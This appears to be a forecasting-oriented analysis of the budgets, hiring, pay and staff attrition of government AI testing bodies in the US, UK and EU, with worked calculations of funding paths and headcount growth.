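Even that range is too narrow, because the years are not independent: the same president was responsible for both reversals in the narrower count. If we count governments instead of years, one in three reversed course during the period. The same correction then gives (1 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 40 per cent over three years, which is equivalent to an annual rate of 1 − 0.6^(1/3), or about 16 per cent. The choice of cases is also suspect, because these three are the best-known AI bodies in the world. A small institute whose government quietly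 cut its funding would not be in the table, just as short-lived agencies were missing from Kaufman's sample.

A working figure of 20 per cent a year lies between the two corrected estimates. The starting table for budgets gives the same figure for the combined chance of closure or a cut of more than 10 per cent, though the match is partly luck. Adding the two figures would count many serious reversals twice, because they would show up as budget cuts, which the table already includes.

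The rate should differ between bodies. Reasonable guesses are 30 per cent a year for the US centre, which has neither a statute nor an obvious sponsor, and 15 per cent each for UK AISI and the AI Office. Over two years, these become 51 per cent (1 − 0.7²) and 28 per cent. The political calendar is a reason not to go higher. A change of party in the White House probably did most to cause the reversals of 2025, and another cannot normally happen before the forecasts resolve, because the next American president takes office in January 2029. Britain does not have to hold an election until that summer, and the next European elections are also due in 2029.

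Incidents push the outlook in the other direction, but so far less than the events of 2026 suggest. The starting table gives each body a 40 per cent chance of a budget rise above 10 per cent in any year, so a forecaster would expect 1.2 such rises a year among three bodies even without an incident. After the Mythos alarm and the Hugging Face breach, only the British institute is known to have new money coming. Congress has not settled the US centre's budget for fiscal 2027 and the EU publishes no figure for its safety unit, so the count may still rise. For now, a serious incident justifies raising the chance of such a budget rise from 40 to perhaps 50 per cent for a body with a clear sponsor, and hardly at all for a body without one.

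## Following money from announcement to funded posts

A government can announce money for an AI testing body a year or more before the body hires anyone with it. In between, the sum can shrink, arrive late or disappear. The steps from announcement to hiring in each system are listed below.

| Step | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The president's budget request | A minister's statement or the annual Budget | The Commission's draft budget |
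| Authorisation | A law that permits the spending | Rarely a separate step | The law that creates the task, here the AI Act |
| Decision on the sum | A yearly appropriations act | A settlement between the Treasury and a department, then a vote in Parliament | A seven-year budget, then a yearly one |
| Release | The White House budget office and the agency's spending plan | Approval by the Treasury or the department | The Commission divides posts among its departments |
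| Posts | NIST opens positions at the centre | UK AISI opens positions | The AI Office opens positions in the safety unit |

In the United States, the risk is greatest at the third step, because Congress writes its own budget and can ignore the president's. A British government normally controls the House of Commons, so a sum the Treasury has agreed nearly always gets through. The harder problem in Britain is working out what ministers promised.

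### Stopgaps and settlements

When Congress has not passed an appropriations act by 1 October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that lets agencies keep spending at roughly the previous year's rate and generally bars new projects. Fiscal 2027 began under one that expires on 11 December 2026. Tom Cole, who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, has proposed extending it to 19 March 2027 in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated 8 December. The amendment also contains full-year budgets for veterans' programmes, military construction and Congress itself, but NIST would stay on the stopgap.

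Suppose the US centre gets $15 million for the fiscal year, but Congress doesn't decide this until 19 March. By then 170 days of the year have passed, and the centre has spent about $4.7 million at last year's rate of $10 million a year. To spend the remaining $10.3 million by the end of September, it would need to spend at a rate of $19.4 million a year, nearly double its previous rate. A large agency can do this by speeding up existing contracts, but a body with a few dozen staff has to hire people first.

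The House's fiscal 2027 bill would let NIST keep its research funds until it has spent them, so the centre would lose months of work to the delay but could keep the money. Congress can also write exceptions into a stopgap, and Cole's text has several, including $78 million for rural housing vouchers and billions more for submarines.

Britain uses multi-year settlements, which fix a department's spending limits for several years ahead. UK AISI's plan of £60 million a year through 2029-30 depends on one. A settlement makes it safer for a small body to offer permanent jobs and sign long computing contracts. It also makes it harder for the body to grow, since the department has already promised the rest of its money to other programmes. The body's budget is still not fully protected, because the limit applies to the whole department, which can usually move money between programmes.

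### The US centre's money in Congress

On 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year, Trump signed the act that provides the centre's current $10 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026).

The president requested much more for fiscal 2027. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a July hearing, shows that $16.053 million of the $17.0 million increase NIST requested for AI was for the centre, and gives the centre's new total as $27 million. These figures add up if the remaining $0.947 million, which NIST lists as adjustments, also goes to the centre. About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign systems, and another $5 million for research, published evaluations of frontier models, and the promotion of AI that protects "free speech and American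 values".

The same request would have cut NIST's total budget by 54 per cent, although about two-thirds of that cut came from dropping one-off projects that Congress had added the year before. Nearly every other NIST programme would have shrunk, which is the best evidence that the centre had support somewhere in the administration. But NIST published the request in April, before Trump's June order gave other agencies the lead on frontier models.

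The House appropriators' report offers the centre up to $15 million, $12 million less than the president wanted. They approved their bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill itself, the House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), went to the full House two days later and has no separate line for the centre. It provides $1 billion for NIST's research account, of which $274.6 million is for local projects. The remaining $725 million is $119 million less than in fiscal 2026, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). The centre's ceiling would therefore rise by 50 per cent, while the budget that pays for NIST's other researchers, some of whom might help the centre, would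 fall by 14 per cent.

On 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft text for a committee vote. The summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, gives NIST $1.1 billion and lists AI among the fields the money should support, but it includes no figure for the centre. Congress set the centre's share for fiscal 2026 in the explanatory statement, so forecasters should look for the number there rather than in the bill. The estimates below treat the Senate's position as unknown.

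None of this is law yet. If the Senate backs the president's figure, a compromise of around $20 million would be unsurprising. If it matches the House's figure, the final amount will probably be no more than $15 million.

#### What an authorisation would add

The bill to establish the centre in law would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. Congress funded the centre in fiscal 2026 without such a law, so an authorisation isn't needed for funding, and appropriators can give less than the authorised amount. In practice, the bill would make the centre harder to abolish and give its supporters a funding figure to cite.

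That number may rise. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, Roll Call reported. The committee therefore never rejected the larger sum. Its chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more than $20 million, but only an amount that would not endanger the bill later. Obernolte admitted that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed, and expected to have a better idea by the time the full House voted.

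The text, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), contains two other limits. The Commerce Secretary could appoint no more than 15 technical experts under its special pay rules, and the section would expire five years after enactment. Obernolte offered and withdrew an amendment to lift the hiring cap as well. The most useful clause for forecasters may be the one requiring a yearly report to Congress on the centre's budget, which would reduce guesswork about its size. Obernolte is also working with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a wider draft that would combine the centre's statute with a ban on many state AI laws. That could improve the statute's chances of passing, or it could tie the statute to a dispute that has little to do with testing.

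The centre has some organised support. In April, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and the centre. Its 26 signatories were advocacy groups, universities, companies and trade bodies. A similar network helped the National Endowment for the Arts survive. But the signatories named no sum, so it is hard to tell whether they would consider the House's $15 million a success.

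#### The distance to $50 million

The threshold in the forecasting question is $50 million in fiscal 2029. Reaching it from $10 million in fiscal 2026 would require growth of 71 per cent a year for three years. If Congress provides $15 million for fiscal 2027, funding would have to grow by 83 per cent in each of the next two years. If it provides the full $27 million, 36 per cent a year would be enough. The fiscal 2027 appropriations act should therefore change the forecast more than the authorisation bill does, unless the authorised sum rises well above $20 million.

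The $50 million is about 0.06 per cent of the $81.06 billion in the Senate committee's bill, so cost is a poor argument against it. But the same bill also has to pay for larger things. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* warns that the 2030 census needs substantial extra money in the last years of the decade, which include fiscal 2029.

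The deadline of 31 December 2028 is probably a bigger obstacle than the census. It comes eight weeks after a presidential election, when the winning side often prefers to wait for the new president. After the five presidential elections from 2008 to 2024, Congress finished the year's appropriations for these agencies by 31 December only once, in 2020. With the small-sample correction used earlier for policy reversals, that gives a probability of (1 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 29 per cent. The probability that Congress provides $50 million for fiscal 2029 by the deadline would therefore be about two-thirds lower than the probability that it does so eventually.

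#### After the president signs

An appropriation does not reach the centre automatically. Strategic Partnerships, a consultancy, notes that the fiscal 2026 act requires NIST's director to provide a spending plan. The White House budget office also releases each agency's money in portions. Because the $10 million is a ceiling, NIST can give the centre less.

The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* warns that, without stronger protective language, the administration may delay or redirect science money that Congress has approved. The foundation campaigns for research funding, so it has reason to stress this risk. The risk to the centre probably depends on who wanted the money. An administration that asked for $27 million has little reason to hold back $15 million, but it might resist spending $50 million that Congress added against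 its wishes.

### Britain's extra £120 million

The British government announced the money on 23 October 2026, five days before the Budget. The report in Hürriyet Daily News does not give the years the money covers or the baseline it adds to. The obvious baseline is the existing £60 million a year, but the years matter much more because the threshold of about £139 million applies only to 2027-28.

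| If the £120 million arrives in equal parts over | Budget in 2027-28 |
|---|---|
| Five years from 2027-28 | £84m |
| Four years from 2026-27 | £90m |
| Three years from 2027-28 | £100m |
| Two years from 2027-28 | £120m |
| 2027-28 alone | £180m |

The three-year version seems the most natural reading, because more than half of 2026-27 had passed before the announcement and the existing plan ends in 2029-30. Under this version, the institute would have £100 million in 2027-28, about 44 per cent more than in 2025-26 after adjusting for inflation of 2.5 per cent a year. That is a large increase for a British budget, but it still falls £39 million short.

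For the answer to be Yes, about £79 million, or two-thirds, of the £120 million would have to fall in 2027-28. This could happen if ministers wanted to buy a lot of computing at the start. Otherwise the institute would need another increase, and would have only a little over a year to get it and spend it. A forecaster who compares "an extra £120 million" with a budget of £60 million could easily conclude that the institute's funding has tripled.

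"Additional" money may also raise a programme's total budget by less than the amount announced. A department under pressure can cut a programme's ordinary budget once the Treasury has given that programme special money. The next set of departmental plans should show whether the £60 million is still there.

### The request for 160 staff in Brussels

In the EU, nobody has announced a large increase for the AI safety unit. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item from September, reports that eight think tanks and dozens of outside experts asked the Commission in an open letter to expand its enforcement team from 36 people to 160 by 2030.

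Counting from August 2026, when enforcement began, to the end of 2030, the request implies growth of 40 per cent a year:

(160 / 36)^(1 / 4.4) − 1 ≈ 0.40

If "by 2030" means the start of that year, the rate is 55 per cent. At 40 per cent, the unit would have about 81 people at the end of 2028, just above the forecasting question's threshold of 80. For the answer to be Yes, the Commission would have to meet the letter's whole request on an even schedule, or hire early and then slow down. AI Founders expects enforcement to be selective and driven by complaints with 36 officials, and to become systematic once the team reaches half the requested size, which is also 80.

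The Commission's goal is 140 full-time equivalents for the entire AI Office, fewer than the letter requests for one team. Even if all of the roughly 15 posts still to be added went to the safety unit, it would grow only from about 40 to 55.

Posts are harder to get than money. At an assumed €200,000 per person, 124 more staff would cost about €25 million a year, a trivial sum in the EU's budget. But the yearly budget also limits how many permanent and temporary officials the Commission may employ, and every department wants more of them.

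The EU's next seven-year budget starts in January 2028, and national governments have to agree on it unanimously, so it is a slow way to add posts to one unit. New posts for 2028 would normally have to be in that year's annual budget, which the EU settles late in 2027. The Commission can add staff faster by transferring officials from other departments, hiring contract staff or borrowing experts from national governments, and all of them count towards the 80. A transfer of 20 people in 2027 would be better evidence for Yes than a large allocation in a draft budget for the 2030s.

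### How many people a budget buys

To convert money into posts, a forecaster needs a cost per head and must say what it includes. At an illustrative $300,000 per person for pay, benefits and office costs, $10 million pays for 33 people, with nothing left for compute or contracts.

The president's request gives a second estimate, because it attaches 34 new posts to the $16.053 million increase, or about $472,000 per post. If each person costs $300,000, the 34 posts take $10.2 million and leave $5.9 million, or 36 per cent, for everything else. The posts are for AI work in a wider NIST programme, so some may be outside the centre. If so, the cost per post at the centre is higher.

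| Yearly sum for the US centre | Where the sum comes from | People at $300,000 | People at $472,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | Fiscal 2026 ceiling | 33 | 21 |
| $15m | House committee, fiscal 2027 | 50 | 32 |
| $20m | Authorisation bill | 67 | 42 |
| $27m | President's request, fiscal 2027 | 90 | 57 |
| $50m | Forecasting question | 167 | 106 |
| $100m | Withdrawn amendment | 333 | 212 |

The last column better indicates how many people could work there, because testers can do very little without compute. Compute may take a growing share of spending as tests of AI agents get longer, which would raise the cost per post above $472,000.

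In Britain, the institute spends an estimated £300,000 to £450,000 in total per employee. At that rate, an extra £40 million a year would support about 90 to 130 more people. But if the money stops in 2030, managers may avoid creating permanent jobs and instead buy computing or fund outside research. Temporary funding therefore supports fewer employees than the same sum in a permanent budget. Even when the bodies can afford new posts, pay and competition for staff largely determine whether they can fill them.

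### Multiplying the steps

Consider the chance that the US centre gets the full $27 million and that NIST opens all 34 posts there by the end of fiscal 2027. The request already exists, and no authorisation is needed, so neither belongs in the calculation. These probabilities for the other steps are judgements:

- Congress provides at least $27 million: 20 per cent
- The full-year act is law by 31 March 2027: 50 per cent
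- The administration releases all of the money: 80 per cent
- NIST opens the posts by 30 September 2027: 70 per cent

If the steps are independent, the probability that all of them succeed is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056, or about 6 per cent. Each step after Congress's decision looks fairly safe, but together they cut the initial 20 per cent chance by nearly three-quarters.

The steps are not independent. A powerful sponsor who gets the money through Congress can also press the budget office to release it and NIST to advertise the jobs. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that the centre has such a sponsor. With one, the four probabilities are 50, 65, 95 and 85 per cent. Without one, they are 10, 45, 75 and 65 per cent. The averages are the same as in the list above, but the combined chance is now

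0.25 × (0.5 × 0.65 × 0.95 × 0.85) + 0.75 × (0.1 × 0.45 × 0.75 × 0.65) ≈ 0.082

or 8 per cent, almost half as high again. Four-fifths of that comes from the case with a sponsor, so a forecaster would learn more by finding out whether one exists than by refining the estimate for any single step.

Each step's probability should be estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded. For the release step, this is the chance that the money is released once Congress has voted $27 million, when the centre would have more support than it has now. The usual mistake is to estimate each step as if the earlier ones were still in doubt, which can make almost any budget increase look impossible if the process is split into ten steps. The same mistake can also make an estimate too high. If Congress raised the budget because it distrusted the administration, its vote would make a delay in releasing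 the money more likely.

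## Hiring and keeping technical staff

In September 2025 the EU AI Office had just over 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. By the following June it had only a little over 140, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The office had gained about 15 people in nine months, less than half the number it had planned to recruit by the end of 2025. These totals don't show whether candidates turned the jobs down, recruits took months to arrive, or new staff replaced colleagues who left.

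The US government also struggles to hire technical staff. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a House hearing that testing experts are especially hard to recruit because they can easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2025), the sponsors of a bill to modernise federal hiring said that slow recruitment and low pay leave critical roles unfilled.

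### How far apart the salaries are

UK AISI offers most technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Expression of Interest*, an advert for research on controlling AI agents. The top salary consists of £74,605 in ordinary civil service pay and a £70,395 "technical allowance". The employer's pension contribution applies only to the base pay, which lowers the earlier estimate of the annual cost of a recruit on the top salary from £187,000 to about £167,000.

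In the United States, NIST's advert *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, which closed in February 2026, offered a salary of $121,785 to $197,200. The upper figure is the general legal limit on federal salaries below the executive ranks. Two months earlier, NIST (2025) advertised a research post at the centre with a maximum salary of $195,200, the previous year's limit.

The European Commission is recruiting contract staff for the AI Office, with technology specialists in function group IV. The *2025 Annual Update of the Remuneration and Pensions of the Officials* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) sets basic pay for that group at €4,449 to €9,335 a month, or about €53,400 to €112,000 a year.

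Gardhouse and colleagues used salary-reporting websites to estimate base pay in the European offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. They also collected the salaries that METR, the private testing organisation, offers its technical staff. The table gives all pay in dollars, converted at $1.34 to the pound and $1.18 to the euro.

| Employer | Yearly base pay, technical roles | Top of range as a multiple of UK AISI's |
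|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, contract staff | $63,000 to $132,000 | 0.7 |
| UK AISI, below senior leadership | $87,000 to $195,000 | 1.0 |
| US centre | $122,000 to $197,000 | 1.0 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 | 1.7 |
| AI companies' European offices, senior roles | $241,000 to $422,000 | 2.2 |

The fairest comparison is between base pay at the top of UK AISI's range and base pay for senior roles in the companies' European offices, many of which are in London. The companies pay about twice as much. METR, whose work is the closest match, pays up to 1.7 times as much as UK AISI. The ratio between company and government pay is probably higher than two for the US centre, which has some posts in San Francisco, because AI companies tend to pay more there than in Europe.

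The companies' top rate is 3.2 times that of the AI Office's contract staff, but the gap in take-home pay is smaller because EU staff pay a tax to the EU instead of national income tax, and those who move from another country may get an expatriation allowance of at least €715 a month. The Commission could also offer more without changing its pay tables by hiring temporary agents, who are paid on the same scale as permanent officials. On that scale, the senior grade AD 12 starts at about €175,000, which is more than UK AISI's ceiling. Few testers would qualify for that grade, but a lead scientist might.

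Company packages worth millions of dollars make the pay gap look much larger. A $2 million package is ten times UK AISI's pay ceiling, but it usually includes shares that the employee receives over several years and that may lose value. Such offers go to sought-after researchers, not to the average engineer who runs tests. They still matter to a small institute because it depends heavily on a few people who could get them. The New York Times reported that many of UK AISI's staff had walked away from multimillion-dollar packages.

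The pay gap is at least as wide for lawyers. Gardhouse and colleagues found that the companies' European offices pay legal and policy staff up to $290,000, which is 2.9 times the $101,000 for legal roles at UK AISI. The AI Office needs lawyers to bring cases against developers, so it could have enough engineers and still struggle to enforce the Act.

### Limits that more pay would not remove

The AI Office opened its vacancy for a lead scientific adviser in late 2024. Euronews (2025) reported that recruitment was still under way in May 2025. The post was still empty in September, as was that of head of the safety unit. The Centre for Future Generations had complained about both vacancies in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* in 2024, more than 100 days after the office was set up. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates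 take other jobs while they wait.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) is a call for about 40 contract staff to start during 2027. Applications closed on 8 September 2026, so some successful applicants will wait less than four months to start and others more than a year. They have to register in a separate EU recruitment database and pass a multiple-choice test before the Commission can hire them. In an earlier call, from December 2024, the Commission expected people to start from the following spring.

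A body can estimate its average number of empty posts by multiplying the number it fills each year by the time, in years, it takes to fill one. A body that fills 40 posts a year and takes six months to fill each will have about 20 empty at any time. If it cuts the delay to three months, it gains about ten people's work without creating any new posts.

**Citizenship.** The Commission can hire only EU citizens, who must also know a second EU language. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that there is probably no formal quota for each country, but that there is an implicit political wish for balance among the 27 member states. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said that there are very few European AI specialists and that many prefer the United States or cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. According to a job board, at least one of the US centre's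 posts, NIST's *AI Standards Architect*, was open only to US citizens.

UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers*. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads its red team, would have been eligible for a job at the AI Office only if he also held an EU passport.

**Security clearance.** Clearance rules limit Britain's openness to foreign staff in its most sensitive work. The two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten. An advert for UK AISI's chemical and biological team, archived by IT Jobs Watch, limited the jobs to people who could pass Developed Vetting, "which is largely restricted to UK nationals". The institute therefore has the smallest pool of candidates for some of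 the work most relevant to catastrophic risk, and if it gets more money, it may fill posts in other teams first.

Specialists who leave an AI company often own shares in it. Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest after joining. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 its valuation was approaching $900 billion. Ignoring dilution by later investors, $10,000 of shares could have become $2.25 million. Hogarth called the decision to sell "expensive", and no civil service salary could make up for it.

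US criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters that would directly affect their finances, unless they have a waiver. A tester at the US centre who kept OpenAI shares could not assess OpenAI's models, and might not be able to assess its rivals' models either. Collin Burns gave up Anthropic stock to become the centre's director, a job that lasted four days, and his experience may deter others with valuable shares from joining. The Commission's 2026 call also applies conflict-of-interest rules to its recruits.

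According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the US centre's bill would let the centre pay up to 15 experts at executive rates. Those rates reached about $250,000 in 2025, roughly a quarter more than the ordinary ceiling but below the middle of METR's pay range. The cap of 15 does not apply to staff paid at normal rates.

The effect of allowing special pay for 15 experts depends on how much the centre grows. The bill's $20 million a year might support 42 people, in which case more than a third of the staff could have special pay. At $100 million a year, 15 experts would be only 7 per cent of the staff. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a wider House bill would authorise $300 million over fiscal 2027 to 2029 and let the centre pay "critical technical experts" more than traditional government limits allow.

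It is hard to say which limit matters most. UK AISI pays more than the AI Office, hires foreigners and has fewer bureaucratic hurdles, and any of the three could explain its larger technical staff. The US centre's top salary is almost the same as UK AISI's, but the centre is much smaller, so pay alone clearly doesn't determine size. With $10 million a year, the centre could not afford a hundred testers even if that many applied.

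### What has worked, and what it costs

UK AISI's exemption from normal pay scales has the best record. The top company rate is about twice the institute's highest ordinary salary. Without the technical allowance, that salary would be about $100,000, and the company rate would be more than four times as high. Transformer reported that the institute grew from nothing in 2023 to about 90 technical staff by August 2025. Hogarth partly credited its freedom from much of the government's bureaucracy.

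An exemption can lose value over time, though. A 2025 advert, IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, had the same £145,000 maximum as the 2026 one. The base salary had risen by £5,835, but the institute had cut the allowance by the same amount, so the most senior ordinary staff got no rise except in their pensions. If the ceiling stays the same and prices rise 2.5 per cent a year, it will have lost about 7 per cent of its real value by 2028.

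Direct hiring speeds up recruitment by letting a US agency skip some of the usual competitive steps. NIST used it to advertise for cyber experts at the centre, citing a "severe shortage of candidates". Direct hiring does not address pay, and there is little evidence yet of how many people it has brought in.

The Commission and UK AISI can both use secondments, which avoid the pay problem when the expert's usual employer keeps paying their salary. NIST also brings in researchers through universities. NIST's *PREP Research Associate* (2026), for example, advertises for an AI scientist to work on cybersecurity. But the home employer can recall its staff, and borrowing them from an AI company would create a conflict of interest. Fellowships have similar weaknesses. A pending U.S. Senate bill has one section on hiring more critical technical experts and another on auditing temporary fellows.

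Some UK AISI staff told The New York Times that they were doing a government "tour of duty". People who would never join the civil service for life may accept two years of lower pay, especially if the job gives them early access to several companies' models. But such short stays increase turnover. If everyone stays exactly two years and start dates are evenly spread, half of the staff leave each year. The AI Office has a milder version of this problem because its contract agents are hired for one year at first and can stay for six at most. Even if they all stayed for six years, about 17 per cent would have to leave each year once their start dates were evenly spread.

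Some people have turned down a lot of money to do this work, which shows that the mission attracts staff. Its appeal is harder to rely on as a body grows, because the first recruits are probably those who care most about the work. A body that doubles in size may have to offer the next group more money. The mission can also lose its appeal when a government changes a body's purpose or pushes out its leaders.

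#### Movement between government and the companies

The government bodies that recruit most effectively have looked for people from the companies they oversee. The British and American institutes both made hiring people with frontier-company experience a performance target, according to the Centre for Future Generations, and within three months the British institute had hired people with more than 50 years of such experience combined. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, came from OpenAI, and the AI Office recruited Simon Möller from Google.

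Testers hired from the industry know how companies build models and what a developer might leave out of a report. They may also go easy on a future employer if they hope to return. UK AISI's record is somewhat reassuring, since it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its red team needed only about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. But outsiders cannot check whether UK AISI has ever softened a finding in the research it keeps private.

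A ban on joining a developer for a year or two after leaving would reduce the temptation, but it would also make the job less attractive to the people the institute most wants. A less restrictive rule would keep testers away from the models of companies they recently worked for or are negotiating a job with, although a team of 30 may have nobody else who knows the subject.

Staff also move between governments. Friederike Grosse-Holz left UK AISI for the AI Office's safety unit, and at least two people went from the AI Office to UK AISI in 2025. These moves change each body's headcount but not the total number of specialists working for governments.

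### The staffing equation

A simple equation connects hiring and attrition, the share of staff who leave in a year:

next year's staff = this year's staff × (1 − attrition) + hires

Suppose a body has 100 technical staff and wants 160 in two years. With no departures, it would need 30 hires a year. With 10 per cent attrition, it needs about 42:

- Year 1: 100 × 0.9 + 42 = 132
- Year 2: 132 × 0.9 + 42 ≈ 161

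With 25 per cent attrition, it needs about 59:

- Year 1: 100 × 0.75 + 59 = 134
- Year 2: 134 × 0.75 + 59 ≈ 160

For any constant attrition rate *a*, the number of hires needed each year is

(160 − 100 × (1 − *a*)²) / (2 − *a*)

At 25 per cent turnover, the body makes about 118 hires in two years to gain 60 people, so roughly half of the hires replace people who leave. Experienced staff also have to train the newcomers. The equation counts someone in their first week the same as someone who has tested models for three years, so it overstates the capacity of a body with high turnover.

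Over two years, hiring matters more than attrition. Compared with a baseline of 42 hires a year and 10 per cent attrition, a one-fifth shortfall in hiring leaves the body with about 16 fewer people, while attrition one-fifth higher than expected, at 12 per cent, leaves it with only about four fewer. However, attrition is harder to observe, and the error could be much larger than a fifth. If attrition is 25 per cent, the body would have only 130 staff after two years with the same hiring.

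Attrition limits how large a body can get, because it stops growing once as many people leave each year as join. Its headcount at that point is the number of annual hires divided by the annual attrition rate. With 42 hires a year, that is 420 people at 10 per cent attrition and 168 at 25 per cent. A body that relies on tours of duty can therefore grow quickly at first and then stop growing without any cut to its budget.

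#### Testing it against the public counts

None of the three bodies appears to publish an attrition rate. The few known departures are mostly of senior people. For example, the AI Security Institute's *About* page still listed Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist in June 2026, but by November the careers page listed him as "Former Chief Scientist". One departure is little evidence of attrition across a whole workforce, but the equation can show which combinations of hiring and attrition fit the public headcounts.

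The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had about 90 technical staff in August 2025. In October 2026 it still gave the number as "over 100" and described itself as "scaling quickly". If it had 105 by then, it had hired about 22 technical people a year assuming 10 per cent annual attrition, or 35 a year assuming 25 per cent. If it had 120, the rates were about 35 and 48. At the same levels of attrition, the worked example requires 42 and 59 hires a year, so to grow from 100 to 160, AISI would probably have to recruit faster than it has since 2025.

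In November 2026 the institute's careers page listed no open technical posts. It may have been waiting for its share of the October money, in which case hiring was then limited by a lack of funded posts rather than a lack of candidates. Adverts for many technical posts in early 2027 would be a good sign that the money had arrived.

Transformer's August 2025 figures also show about 250 staff in total, only 36 per cent of them technical. That total is well above the earlier estimate of 133 to 200. If it has not fallen since, UK AISI, the US centre and the EU's AI safety unit together employ a little over 300 people.

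The AI Office's growth from 125 to 140 staff in nine months is consistent with about 25 hires at 10 per cent attrition, or about 39 at 25 per cent. The Commission could therefore have made the 35 hires it had planned and still grown by only 15. Forecasters should therefore be careful about inferring growth from announcements of new recruits. In November 2025 MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported plans for another 53, but seven months later the total was still a little over 140.

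The call for about 40 contract staff in 2027 is the best evidence so far that the safety unit will grow. The "additional 38 people" that McNeil (2026) reported in July in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* may be these future posts rather than staff already at work. Most of the jobs are in the safety and regulation units, and they include posts for lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals as well as technologists. The Commission has reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment if it does not get the budget.

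If the safety unit starts 2027 with 40 people, gets half of the 40 recruits and loses 10 per cent of its staff a year, it will have 56 people at the end of 2027. It would then need about 30 more hires in 2028 to reach the forecasting question's threshold of 80. If it gets all 40 recruits, it will have 76 people and need only about 12 more. With 25 per cent attrition, it would need about 43 hires in 2028 if it had got half the recruits, and about 28 if it had got them all. The call makes Yes more likely than the office's old goal of 140 staff did, but the Commission would have to recruit again in 2028 in all four cases.

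## Competition inside government for AI specialists

Most AI specialists in the US government put AI to use in benefit offices, hospitals, laboratories and the armed forces, and will never examine a developer's model. In 2025, 41 US agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, five times as many as in 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Many of these uses involve office paperwork, and others help process benefits or support law enforcement.

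Counting every AI specialist in government as an overseer leads to large errors. Tech Force, the biggest current US hiring programme for technologists, had 10 people at work in May 2026 and about 500 in November. If the US centre has 28 staff, the middle of the earlier estimate of 17 to 40, including Tech Force makes American oversight capacity appear to grow from 38 people to about 528 in six months, even though Congress gave the centre no extra money in that time.

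### Where the specialists go

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal hiring policy, launched Tech Force in December 2025. It wanted 1,000 mostly early-career technologists in the first cohort and has about half that number, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). OPM finds and assesses the candidates, but agencies have to hire and pay them. LawAI's *US Tech Force* notes that the programme's listed projects include AI implementation, application development and digital services, but not evaluating AI models. LawAI thinks evaluation would fit the programme well and might attract better applicants.

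Tech Force's predecessor was the "AI talent surge" across the government, started by Biden's executive order of October 2023, which also led to the US AI Safety Institute. By October 2024 the White House had reported 250 hires, and officials planned more than 500 others by September 2025, according to Lawfare. The recruits worked on problems such as Social Security waiting times and tax filing. Angelica Quirarte, who helped to hire about 250 of them, estimated in April 2025 that 10 per cent were still in government, according to TIME's *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (2025). That is one recruiter's guess, but it implies that about 25 remained, when officials had planned to hire more than 750 in total by that September.

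Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) explains that many of the recruits were still on probation when the mass dismissals began in February 2025. Others worked for digital teams that the new administration closed or repurposed. The administration lost the people who were installing AI in government even though it wanted more of it, so political support for a technology does little to protect the staff who work on it.

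The largest sum is $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, a White House effort to speed up scientific research with AI that had no set budget when it began in November 2025. Kovac (2026) reported in July, in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, that the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. The sum is 500 times the US centre's yearly budget, but it will pay for research awards, datasets and facilities, so it can't be converted into a number of staff. NIST (2026) joined the mission in August through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure, so an expansion of NIST's AI work may have nothing to do with testing frontier models.

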